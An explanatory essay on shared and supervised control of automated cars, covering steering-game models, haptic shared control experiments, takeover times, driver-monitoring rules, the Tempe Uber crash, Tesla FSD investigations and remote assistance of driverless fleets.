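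It might seem that two parties who anticipate each other would avoid the box in the road. But a small invented model suggests otherwise. Suppose each party's steering adds to the other's, and each tries to keep its own cost as low as possible:

cost = (total steering − preferred angle)² + (own steering)²

The second part stands for effort. If the machine did nothing, the shopper would steer 5° left, halfway to the angle she prefers. The machine's best response to that is 7.5° right, and her best response to the machine is then 8.75° left. The responses settle only when she contributes 10° left and the machine 10° right. In this Nash solution, the car hits the box, and each party steers twice as hard as it would alone.

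The driver still doesn't get her way if she is made the leader, which in this mathematical sense means that she moves first, not that she has authority. She foresees that the machine will counter whatever she does, so she saves effort and steers only 6° left. The machine responds by steering 8° right, and the car turns 2° right, away from the side she chose.

The driver-led system that Wu and his co-authors describe works better because its designers made the automation's goal depend on the driver's: it follows the path she intends. With that goal, the machine in the example would also steer left. Anticipation is useful once the two goals are compatible, but it doesn't make them compatible.

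A different kind of game treats the driver as a source of uncertainty. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) search for a strategy that keeps the car safe for every driver action that a model of human behaviour allows. If no such strategy exists, the designers can refine the model or give the automation more actions to choose from, such as emergency braking as well as a warning. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous gaps in a design, but it falls well short of partnership because it treats the driver's choices, like the weather and the traffic, as things the automation can't control. The researchers tried the method on a simulated human in a simplified driving scene.

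### The horse and the rider

In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), Flemisch, Adams and colleagues propose that automated vehicles should work like horses. In their example, a cyclist is riding through a crowded park, late for an appointment. He can't read a map and steer at the same time, so he keeps stopping. A policeman on horseback moves easily through the same crowd while looking around and talking to people, because the horse avoids trees and pedestrians by itself.

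The rider stays informed through the reins and the saddle. He can give the horse a loose rein and attend to something else, or take a tight rein and direct it closely. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down and try to get his attention. Flemisch and his co-authors wanted vehicles to provide similar physical feedback through, for example, an active joystick, and to let a driver reassert control by gripping more tightly.

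The metaphor suggests what blending lacks, a way for the driver to change the car's plan. A horse about to pass the box in the road on the right can go left when it feels the rein, instead of walking into the box. The shopper would feel the car begin to move right, tighten her grip and steer left, and the car would then switch to the left-hand path. Ordinary haptic guidance lets her feel the car's steering but doesn't change its plan. If her arms and the motor act like equally stiff springs pulling 10° in opposite directions, the wheel stays in the middle. If she tensed her arms until they were three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel would turn 5° left, which is still not enough to miss the box.

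*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes H-Mode, in which the driver and a highly automated car cooperate through touch and other signals. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested a system on eight people that adjusted the strength of its guidance according to how hard they gripped the control. They suggest that grip could serve as an intuitive manual override if the guidance malfunctioned.

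Designers who use the metaphor differ on whether the driver should have final authority over the car. Flemisch and colleagues want the driver to keep it. Plebe, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed cognition for collaboration between human drivers and self-driving cars*, built a simulated car in which the driver uses the wheel and pedals to give hints, such as a nudge towards the next lane. The car changes lanes if it can do so safely, but it can dismiss a hint that is dangerous or too slight to matter, so the driver can't force it to act.

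The comparison with a horse also leaves the philosophical dispute unsettled, since Plebe and her co-authors use the horse as a model of collaboration, while Köhler counts horses among the agents that people use as instruments. Flemisch and his co-authors acknowledge that riding takes substantial training, that horses aren't perfect, and that it would be premature to expect engineers to build something as intelligent as a horse.

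### The Delft experiment

In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, George and his co-authors compared haptic shared control with traded control when the software was about to cause a collision. The 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h automatically, so they only had to steer. Each drive covered 1.4 km of rural road in about 103 seconds, during which they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came towards them.

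Each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order. The automation followed a path the researchers had recorded beforehand. At one point in every automated drive, this path cut across a motorcyclist, as it might if the car's sensors had failed to detect him. No warning sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

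They made eight predictions about how driving would differ between the modes, and the results supported four. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Highest torque the driver applied | Lower | 0.57 |
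| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | More | 1.37 |
| Conflict between the two steering torques | No detected difference | – |
| Steering reversals | No detected difference | – |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | No detected difference | – |
| Deviation from the recorded path | No detected difference | – |

The two largest differences are also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers measured reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes. Under traded control, they recorded a reaction when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off. Under shared control, the automation never switched off, so they recorded a reaction when her torque began to conflict with the motor's. They counted takeovers in a similar way, so a driver who briefly leaned against the guidance was counted as taking over, even though the motor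 was still steering with her. Some of the apparent advantage of shared control may come from these definitions.

Peak torque and time to collision don't have this problem. Drivers under shared control made gentler corrections and had slightly longer times to collision, which fits the idea that they were reacting earlier. The time-to-collision result is fairly weak, however, because its p-value was 0.03, and with eight comparisons a result like that could easily be due to chance.

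The researchers had also expected less conflict under shared control, meaning less steering by driver and motor in opposite directions, but they found no evidence of this. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a driver and motor sharing control will steer in the same direction.

### Feeling understood by a car that isn't listening

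After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Most came from research on meaningful human control, a standard for whether people are properly in charge of an automated system.

With shared control, drivers gave higher ratings for how far they had sufficient control, understood the car and were "working together towards the same goal". They also felt safer and trusted the car more. Their ratings didn't differ between the two modes on whether the car had understood their intentions or on how responsible they felt, and felt responsibility was fairly high in both. The researchers had made no predictions about these comparisons and didn't correct for running many tests, so they treat the results as leads for future experiments.

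As the researchers had predicted, drivers felt less understood when there was more conflict in the steering. For each standard deviation of extra conflict, the rating for "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" fell by about a third of a unit on the scale used in the analysis (p = 0.001). Drivers also wrote in their comments that strong resistance made them feel misunderstood.

But the car didn't understand the drivers, since its path was fixed before they arrived and its controller didn't adapt to them. As George and his co-authors point out, designers can make people feel understood by a car by tuning its steering carefully, without any intelligence or adaptation. The same caution applies to the ratings for working together, because nothing in the controller represented what the driver was trying to do.

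The rating for working together also did not vary with any of the steering measures the researchers tested it against, including conflict. They attribute this to drivers judging cooperation by particular moments, such as a smooth correction or a badly timed return to the lane, which disappear in an average over the whole drive. This is plausible, and a later experiment could test it by asking drivers about individual manoeuvres.

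Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their actual control. Those who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, possibly because late reactions require bigger corrections, which people notice more than small ones. A carmaker that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore end up preferring a system in which drivers step in later.

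How responsible drivers felt also depended on more than who was steering. One driver felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a move, and another did under traded control when physically disengaged from the wheel. Overall ratings were similar in the two modes, perhaps partly because the researchers had told everyone to intervene.

### How far the results reach

The Delft drivers were students and staff at the university, aged 23 to 36, and many had little experience of automated cars. The controllers were deliberately simple. The traded version gave no takeover request or warning sound, and the shared version couldn't adjust its path to the driver's. A commercial system that did these things might narrow the gap between the modes or reverse it.

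The driver was also always right about the motorcyclist. If she had been drifting towards him while the software steered clear, shared control would have resisted her, whereas traded control would have given her control as soon as she applied 0.2 N m of torque. George and his co-authors name such cases as a priority for future work. They matter for the choice of design because a system that yields easily to the driver does so whether or not her correction is right.

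Wu and colleagues studied speed instead of steering, in a car that must find a gap before changing lanes. Their system adds the automation's acceleration to the driver's and adapts to an estimate of how demanding the driver finds the task. In simulations based on recorded traffic, one version reduced disturbances to the cars behind and shortened lane changes. A second version, designed to intervene as little as possible, had smaller benefits for traffic and lane changes but interfered less with the driver and gave a more comfortable ride.

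They also compared the second version with data from real Level 2 cars, and it changed lanes earlier than those cars did, with slightly less stability. No driver felt the assistance, though, so the results don't show whether people would accept it. Wu and colleagues say that the driver keeps authority because her input always counts. But if she accelerates and the automation brakes equally hard, the two inputs cancel out, and hers has no effect even though it was counted.

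*Haptic Shared Control* warned in 2011 that the evidence for the method came mostly from short-term tests, and that researchers knew little about whether drivers would come to depend on the guidance or lose their skills. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) used the guidance to teach driving skills. It put 48 people, with an average age of 23, in a racing simulator at the University of Michigan, where a sensor on the steering column measured their torque so that the system could share the steering with them. The simulator didn't move, so its designers added small hills and grass fields to help drivers sense their speed. In a real car, a driver would also feel the car swerve, which might change how hard they resist the guidance.

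## The driver as supervisor and the return of control

Sharing the steering keeps a driver continuously involved. In many supervised cars, though, she has little to do except watch, and must step in when the software makes a mistake. Suppose the shopper's car is approaching a stationary truck that its software has missed. To avoid a crash, she has to be watching the road, notice the truck, understand that the car won't stop for it, decide whether to brake or swerve, and act in time.

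### Why watching is harder than driving

The problem is older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, whose designers often saw the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. That left the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which usually included taking over when the automation failed.

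Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to spot rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A driver can likewise rest a hand on the wheel without thinking about the road.

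Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the correction is no longer enough. For instance, a car's software might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, and a driver with her hands in her lap would feel nothing unusual. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Someone who has been running a plant by hand knows its state and what is likely to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A driver who has been reading on the motorway may have only a few seconds to work out where the other cars are when the car returns control.

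Checking a machine's decisions is also awkward when designers installed it because it decides better or faster than a person. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for driving, since any driver knows that a car shouldn't hit a truck. The driver's difficulty is more often timing, because a car that will brake late and a car that won't brake at all behave the same way until they are quite close to the obstacle.

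Finally, skills fade without use, and the operator who takes over probably needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. Drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering could also lack manual experience.

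The half-hour figure doesn't carry over directly to cars, because a motorway offers more to look at than a dial and a driver has an interest in not crashing. But measurements on real roads also suggest that people pay less attention when they supervise automation. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The drivers had spent more time looking at things unrelated to driving before they switched it off than afterwards, and they didn't make up for this with longer looks at the road.

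Supervision may also affect how drivers see their own role. George and colleagues review research in which, as automation increased, people felt less as if they were causing what happened. People who don't feel they caused something are less ready to accept moral responsibility for it. The law may therefore hold drivers responsible for car movements they no longer feel they caused.

### Silent failures and takeover requests

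A Level 2 driver has to catch mistakes that the software makes but doesn't detect. Engineers call these silent failures because the car gives no warning, as in the Delft experiment with the motorcyclist. A Level 3 car is supposed to monitor the road and detect many problems itself before it issues a takeover request, but the user still has to understand the situation, decide what to do and act.

Supervising the car and responding to a takeover request call for different designs. A louder takeover request helps a Level 3 user who is watching a film, but it doesn't help a Level 2 driver when the car's software hasn't detected a problem.

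Some Level 2 cars do check their own limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras, has software that should warn the driver when fog or sun glare obscures the view. CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in 2026 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found evidence that this software can fail to detect poor visibility and that in some crashes it hadn't warned drivers in time. Bainbridge described this difficulty with alarms. A driver who expects a warning in fog may be less prepared than one who never expected any.

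### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. They defined take-over time as the time from a take-over request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The experiments yielded 520 average times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

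Much of this spread reflects how much time drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers with that much time don't need to take the wheel immediately and may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

| Condition | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Level 2 | 2.14 s |
| Level 3 and above | 2.80 s |
| High urgency | 2.25 s |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
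| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s |

These rows compare experiments that also differed in other ways. For example, Level 3 experiments tended to give people more time and more distracting tasks. Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of cause and effect. In those, holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. People were one second faster on their second takeover. This matters because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on the road may get a takeover request after months without one. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

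On the motorway at 130 km/h, the shopper's car covers about 180 metres in 5 seconds. Suppose it detects an obstacle that far ahead and asks her to take over. If she takes the average 2.72 seconds, the car travels 98 metres before she touches the brake. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 81 or 82 metres, so she stops less than a metre from the obstacle. If she has a phone in her hand and takes 3.61 seconds, she hits the obstacle at about 80 km/h.

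Stopping distances are shorter in town, but drivers also have less time to respond. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels about 35 metres before braking and another 12 while braking. She cannot stop in time for anything that steps out less than about 47 metres ahead, though she may be able to steer round it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes come from the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and that average take-over times give little indication of how common such drivers are. Some experiments also had participants who never responded. They had no take-over time to include in the averages, which makes drivers as a group look faster than they are.

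For these reasons the meta-analysis doesn't recommend a safe warning time, though it reports suggestions from earlier reviews. In one, reviewers thought less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and in another, 10 seconds seemed adequate. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, so it must be able to recognise a stationary obstacle from at least that far away to give this much warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles for this purpose, and expect only small gains from further work on new kinds of alert.

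### Touching the wheel and driving well

Many of the experiments measured take-over time up to the moment when the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Reaching either threshold doesn't mean the driver did the right thing. In several experiments, people under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. A short take-over time may even be a bad sign, since people respond fastest when they are closest to crashing.

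In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking back control. At 130 km/h, the car travels well over a kilometre in that time, with the driver in charge but driving less well than usual.

This gap affects the second car on the grocery trip most. If the motorway automation hands over just before the exit, the shopper has to join a slip road, slow down and perhaps merge while she is still readjusting to driving. It would be safer to hand over a minute earlier, on a straight stretch. The car can easily do that for a planned exit, but not for an unexpected obstacle.

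### Monitoring the driver

Because people supervise poorly when left alone, designers have added systems that monitor the driver. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and sensors detect whether her hands are on the wheel. If she looks away for too long, the car warns her with increasing urgency and eventually stops.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE (the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules), sets minimum standards for such monitoring in Level 2 cars. The United States doesn't apply it. For speeds above 10 km/h, the original text sets a deadline for starting each response to a distracted driver. The distances below show how far a car at a constant 130 km/h would travel by each deadline.

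| Response | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 181 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 289 m |
| Instruction to take control immediately | 13 s | 469 m |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 18 s | 650 m |

Manufacturers can act sooner or skip stages. Warnings about hands follow a slower schedule. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, and the stronger one comes up to 10 seconds later. If the driver ignores the warnings and the car has to begin more than one such stop, the system must stay off until she restarts the car.

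These intervals are long compared with the 2 or 3 seconds in which a silent failure can end in a crash, so this kind of monitoring can't protect a driver who looks away at the wrong moment. At best, drivers look away less often because they learn that doing so triggers a warning.

The rules for what counts as paying attention are also fairly generous. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count, but a driver who has looked away can count as attentive again after looking at a relevant part of the road for as little as a fifth of a second. UNECE requires manufacturers to have some way of dealing with drivers who glance up just often enough to avoid warnings.

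Most monitoring systems also take little account of the traffic. Wang and colleagues describe them as isolated alarms that issue standard alerts. A two-second look at the radio is probably harmless on an empty motorway but reckless beside a school, yet a simple timer responds the same way in both places.

UNECE's rules depend on the driver being able to intervene. She must be able to override the car at any time, and doing so by steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms. The design must also allow for her reaction time, so that she can intervene safely in the middle of a manoeuvre. Yet UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't directly detect whether a driver is mentally engaged, and that people are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works.

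In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then drove towards a stationary car or a rubbish bag without reacting. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them beforehand.

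The reminders kept the drivers watching the road, but the drivers failed at a later step of supervision. They could see the obstacle but seem to have expected the car to deal with it. A gaze camera would have classified them as attentive. This was one test-track study, and drivers approaching a real truck might be more suspicious, but it is strong evidence that a driver can watch the road without supervising the car.

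Manufacturers have also differed in how seriously they take monitoring. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems. It gave 11 of them its lowest rating, "poor", and none its highest.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The operator's task was like that of a Level 2 driver, except that she was employed to do it.

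The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 100 metres away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

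The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash and turned the wheel only at the last instant. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The Board also blamed Uber for making that failure more likely. The company had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and Uber had no adequate way to deal with complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The Board also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and Arizona's oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

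The crash shows how two weaknesses can combine. Uber's engineers could accept a one-second pause because they relied on the operator to brake, and the operator could look at her phone because she relied on the car, which nearly always drove safely without her help. The same thing can happen in the shopper's car without anyone deciding on it, as she comes to trust the software more while it still depends on her.

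### Supervised cars in late 2026

The UN's rules for Level 2 cars are changing quickly. In June 2026 the countries that apply them adopted a series of amendments to Regulation 171 and a separate regulation for self-driving cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The amendments cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, both away from motorways and while it isn't prompting the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). They also tighten driver monitoring. A separate proposal from April would amend an earlier version of the regulation to permit hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

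These changes reduce what drivers must do with their hands and rely more on their eyes. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving proper. The Chinese representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before extending them. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This reply explains why the amendments were frequent, but it doesn't establish whether anyone had evaluated the earlier rules.

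Level 3 cars have become rarer. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported in 2026 that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to American consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. The two German systems are apparently being phased out, so few new buyers are likely to receive a takeover request on the road.

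Researchers know most about how drivers respond to an alarm, but most drivers of automated cars have to notice problems when no alarm sounds. Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 458 came from Level 3 or above, and only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request. They also excluded experiments in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel.

NHTSA has been examining that duty in two investigations of Tesla's FSD. It opened the first in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian and three other crashes occurred in poor visibility. About a year and a half later, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage reached when it has enough information to suggest that a defect may be real and significant. By then the investigation covered more than 3.2 million vehicles, and Land Line counted nine crashes under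 examination.

The second investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it covered 2.9 million vehicles and, by that December, 62 complaints. Many of the drivers in these accidents told regulators that the car had given no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

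Both accounts can be true. A Level 2 system isn't required to warn of mistakes it hasn't detected, so the lack of a warning doesn't excuse a driver who wasn't looking. But telling a driver to be ready doesn't ensure that she can react when a car suddenly swerves across a junction.

In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. According to the company's data, its driver assistance was engaged. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases from federal records. "Engaged" means only that the system was switched on. Judging whether supervision failed requires knowing what the car did, what it displayed, where the driver was looking and how long the driver had to respond.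 The public usually can't find this out because federal records on such crashes are heavily redacted.

### What the safety figures measure

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes with driver assistance switched on. That distance is much longer than the figures it gives for its cars with assistance off and for American drivers generally. Critics accept the arithmetic but object to the comparison, mainly because people use driver assistance most on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per kilometre anyway.

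An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million kilometres on motorways and once every 1 million on other roads, with or without driver assistance. If 90 per cent of assisted driving is on motorways, assisted cars would crash about once every 3.1 million kilometres. If only 30 per cent of unassisted driving is on motorways, unassisted cars would crash about once every 1.3 million. Assistance would appear to make driving more than twice as safe, although the whole difference comes from the type of road.

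The comparison with American drivers in general has further problems. The average car on the road is older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Official statistics may also count minor collisions that Tesla leaves out because no airbag inflated. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' age, most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

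There is little independent evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that it reduced crashes beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking already achieve. The systems studied were older than those now on sale, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from newer ones.

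Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. If FSD makes a dangerous mistake every thousand kilometres and drivers catch nearly all of them, the crash figures will look good. Those figures would then be evidence that drivers supervise well, and a poor reason to tell them they can relax.

### When a driver can't use her authority

A driver keeps legal authority over a supervised car throughout the trip, but she can use that authority only if she can respond in the time available. This time runs from the moment she could first tell that something is wrong to the last moment when braking or steering would still help.

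When a failure is silent, how soon the driver can notice it depends partly on how the car normally drives. Suppose the shopper's car is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h, and that it usually starts to brake 50 metres away. If it has missed the queue, her first sign is that it doesn't brake at that point. With a reaction time of 2.14 seconds, the average for Level 2 experiments, she travels 30 metres and has 20 left, which is enough for a hard stop. Now suppose that the car usually brakes at 35 metres. By the time she reacts, she has about 5 metres left, and she hits the last car at around 37 km/h. She was equally attentive in both cases, but the engineers' choice of a later braking point left her too little time to stop.

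If a nervous driver always brakes before the car normally would, she never lets the automation do its job and might as well drive herself. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment with a similar result. Computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions, and checking the computer added to their work.

In Tempe, by contrast, the operator had several seconds in which she could have acted if she had been watching. She had the ability to use her authority, but gave up that ability when she picked up her phone. Uber could have foreseen that some operators would do this after many uneventful hours alone in a car, so her lapse doesn't mean that its system of supervision was sound.

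A fair test of a design would therefore use ordinary drivers who have spent weeks with a car that rarely makes mistakes, and would count those who respond slowly or not at all. Showing that an alert driver could have prevented a crash is not enough. If many drivers in the test can't intervene in time, the carmaker has given its customers a duty that it knows they will often fail to perform.

Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants was stricter than anything in the rules for cars. She wrote that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Regulation 171 partly meets this standard by requiring Level 2 cars to have automatic emergency braking. The braking helps least when it relies on the same cameras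 as the driving software, because both may then miss the same truck.

By this standard, a driver's authority is strongest on an open road with a long view, in a car that fails obviously or gives her ten seconds' notice. It is weakest in town, where a failure without warning may leave her two seconds or less to react. New Level 2 systems are taking on more of the driving in town, so her legal authority is a poor guide to what she can prevent.

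## Remote supervision of cars without a driver

If a human steps in during a driverless taxi ride, it is normally a worker in an office, who may be in another country and has probably never dealt with that car before.

Seven American operators described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026) runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox work mainly on passenger vehicles. The letters are detailed, but the companies had an interest in making their cars sound independent.

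### How a car asks for help

Suppose cones and a parked lorry block the lane where the taxi was going to drop the shopper off. Motional's letter describes a similar case, which goes roughly like this:

1. The car recognises that the scene is unusual and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a worker a request, with information about the situation and a plan for getting past. The worker can use the car's outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin.
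3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach a clear outer lane.
4. The car checks the path against what its sensors detect at that moment. It sets off if the way is clear and waits if something is in the path.
5. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out to it.

Waymo's cars don't always stop before requesting help. Waymo told Markey that the cars may request more context even when they could confidently continue, and that they keep making their own driving decisions in the meantime. Software sends each request to an available worker with the right certification, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. Some requests, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, have little to do with traffic. According to the company, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before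 anyone answers.

This arrangement avoids one of the problems that Bainbridge found in control rooms, because workers don't have to spend hours watching a machine that is running normally. But it worsens another, which is that workers have to step in without knowing what has just happened. A remote worker has a few seconds to make sense of a junction in a city they may never have visited.

### Driving from a distance

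A remote driver steers and brakes the car herself, so she needs up-to-date pictures. Video takes time to reach her, and her commands take time to reach the car. Motional's delays are about 300 milliseconds from car to remote worker and 80 milliseconds from worker to car. Its remote workers don't drive the cars, but if they did, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 5 metres in those 380 milliseconds, on top of the distance it covered while the worker reacted.

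Delay also makes steering harder. If the car drifts left, the remote driver sees the drift late and her correction arrives later still. She may then turn the wheel too far and have to steer back. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

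Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, for instance to move a car stuck in a bad position. The worker can take control only if the car is stationary or barely moving, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 1.7 metres during a delay of 380 milliseconds.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in a fast lane next to the hard shoulder, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, workers had used the tool only in training.

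The table combines the operators' letters with figures that Markey's staff obtained in follow-up questions.

| Operator | One-way signal delay | Where the workers are | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
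| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | United States | No |

Markey's office treats the variation in these delays as a serious risk, and criticises Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, where the delay is two-thirds longer. This concern is well founded for remote driving but less convincing for remote assistance, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when the car is stationary and the worker needs several seconds to look at the scene. A car that checks the path with its own sensors before it moves also depends less on the worker having an up-to-date picture. In remote assistance, the wait for a free worker is the delay that can do real damage.

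### Who has the final word

All seven operators say their cars will reject unsafe advice. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

On this account, the worker resembles a passer-by who helps a lorry driver reverse into a parking space. The driver welcomes the help but still checks the mirrors and stops if the passer-by has missed something. Similarly, if the worker says "go" but the car's software classifies the path as unsafe, the software overrides the worker's instruction.

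The software's check has limits. Markey's office reports a case from the National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can check whether a path is empty, but it has much more trouble checking a worker's answer to a question its software couldn't resolve. If the worker wrongly says that a bus isn't letting children off, the lane beside the bus may still look clear, so the car has no reason to reject the answer.

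Workers can also have more power than the word "advice" suggests. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car at a dark traffic light may ask a worker to confirm that it can proceed, and that it then waits for the answer. Less than three weeks later, the company stressed in its letter to Markey that its cars keep making decisions while a request is open. Both statements may be true of different kinds of request. But when the car waits, it moves only if the worker and the software both agree, so a worker who is busy with another car holds it up without meaning to.

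### How many workers a fleet needs

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The requests add up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about eight workers busy. The company would need somewhat more than eight to keep cars from waiting too long, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals.

If a city-wide fault made each car request help 12 times per hour of driving, the company would need 100 workers to keep all the cars moving.

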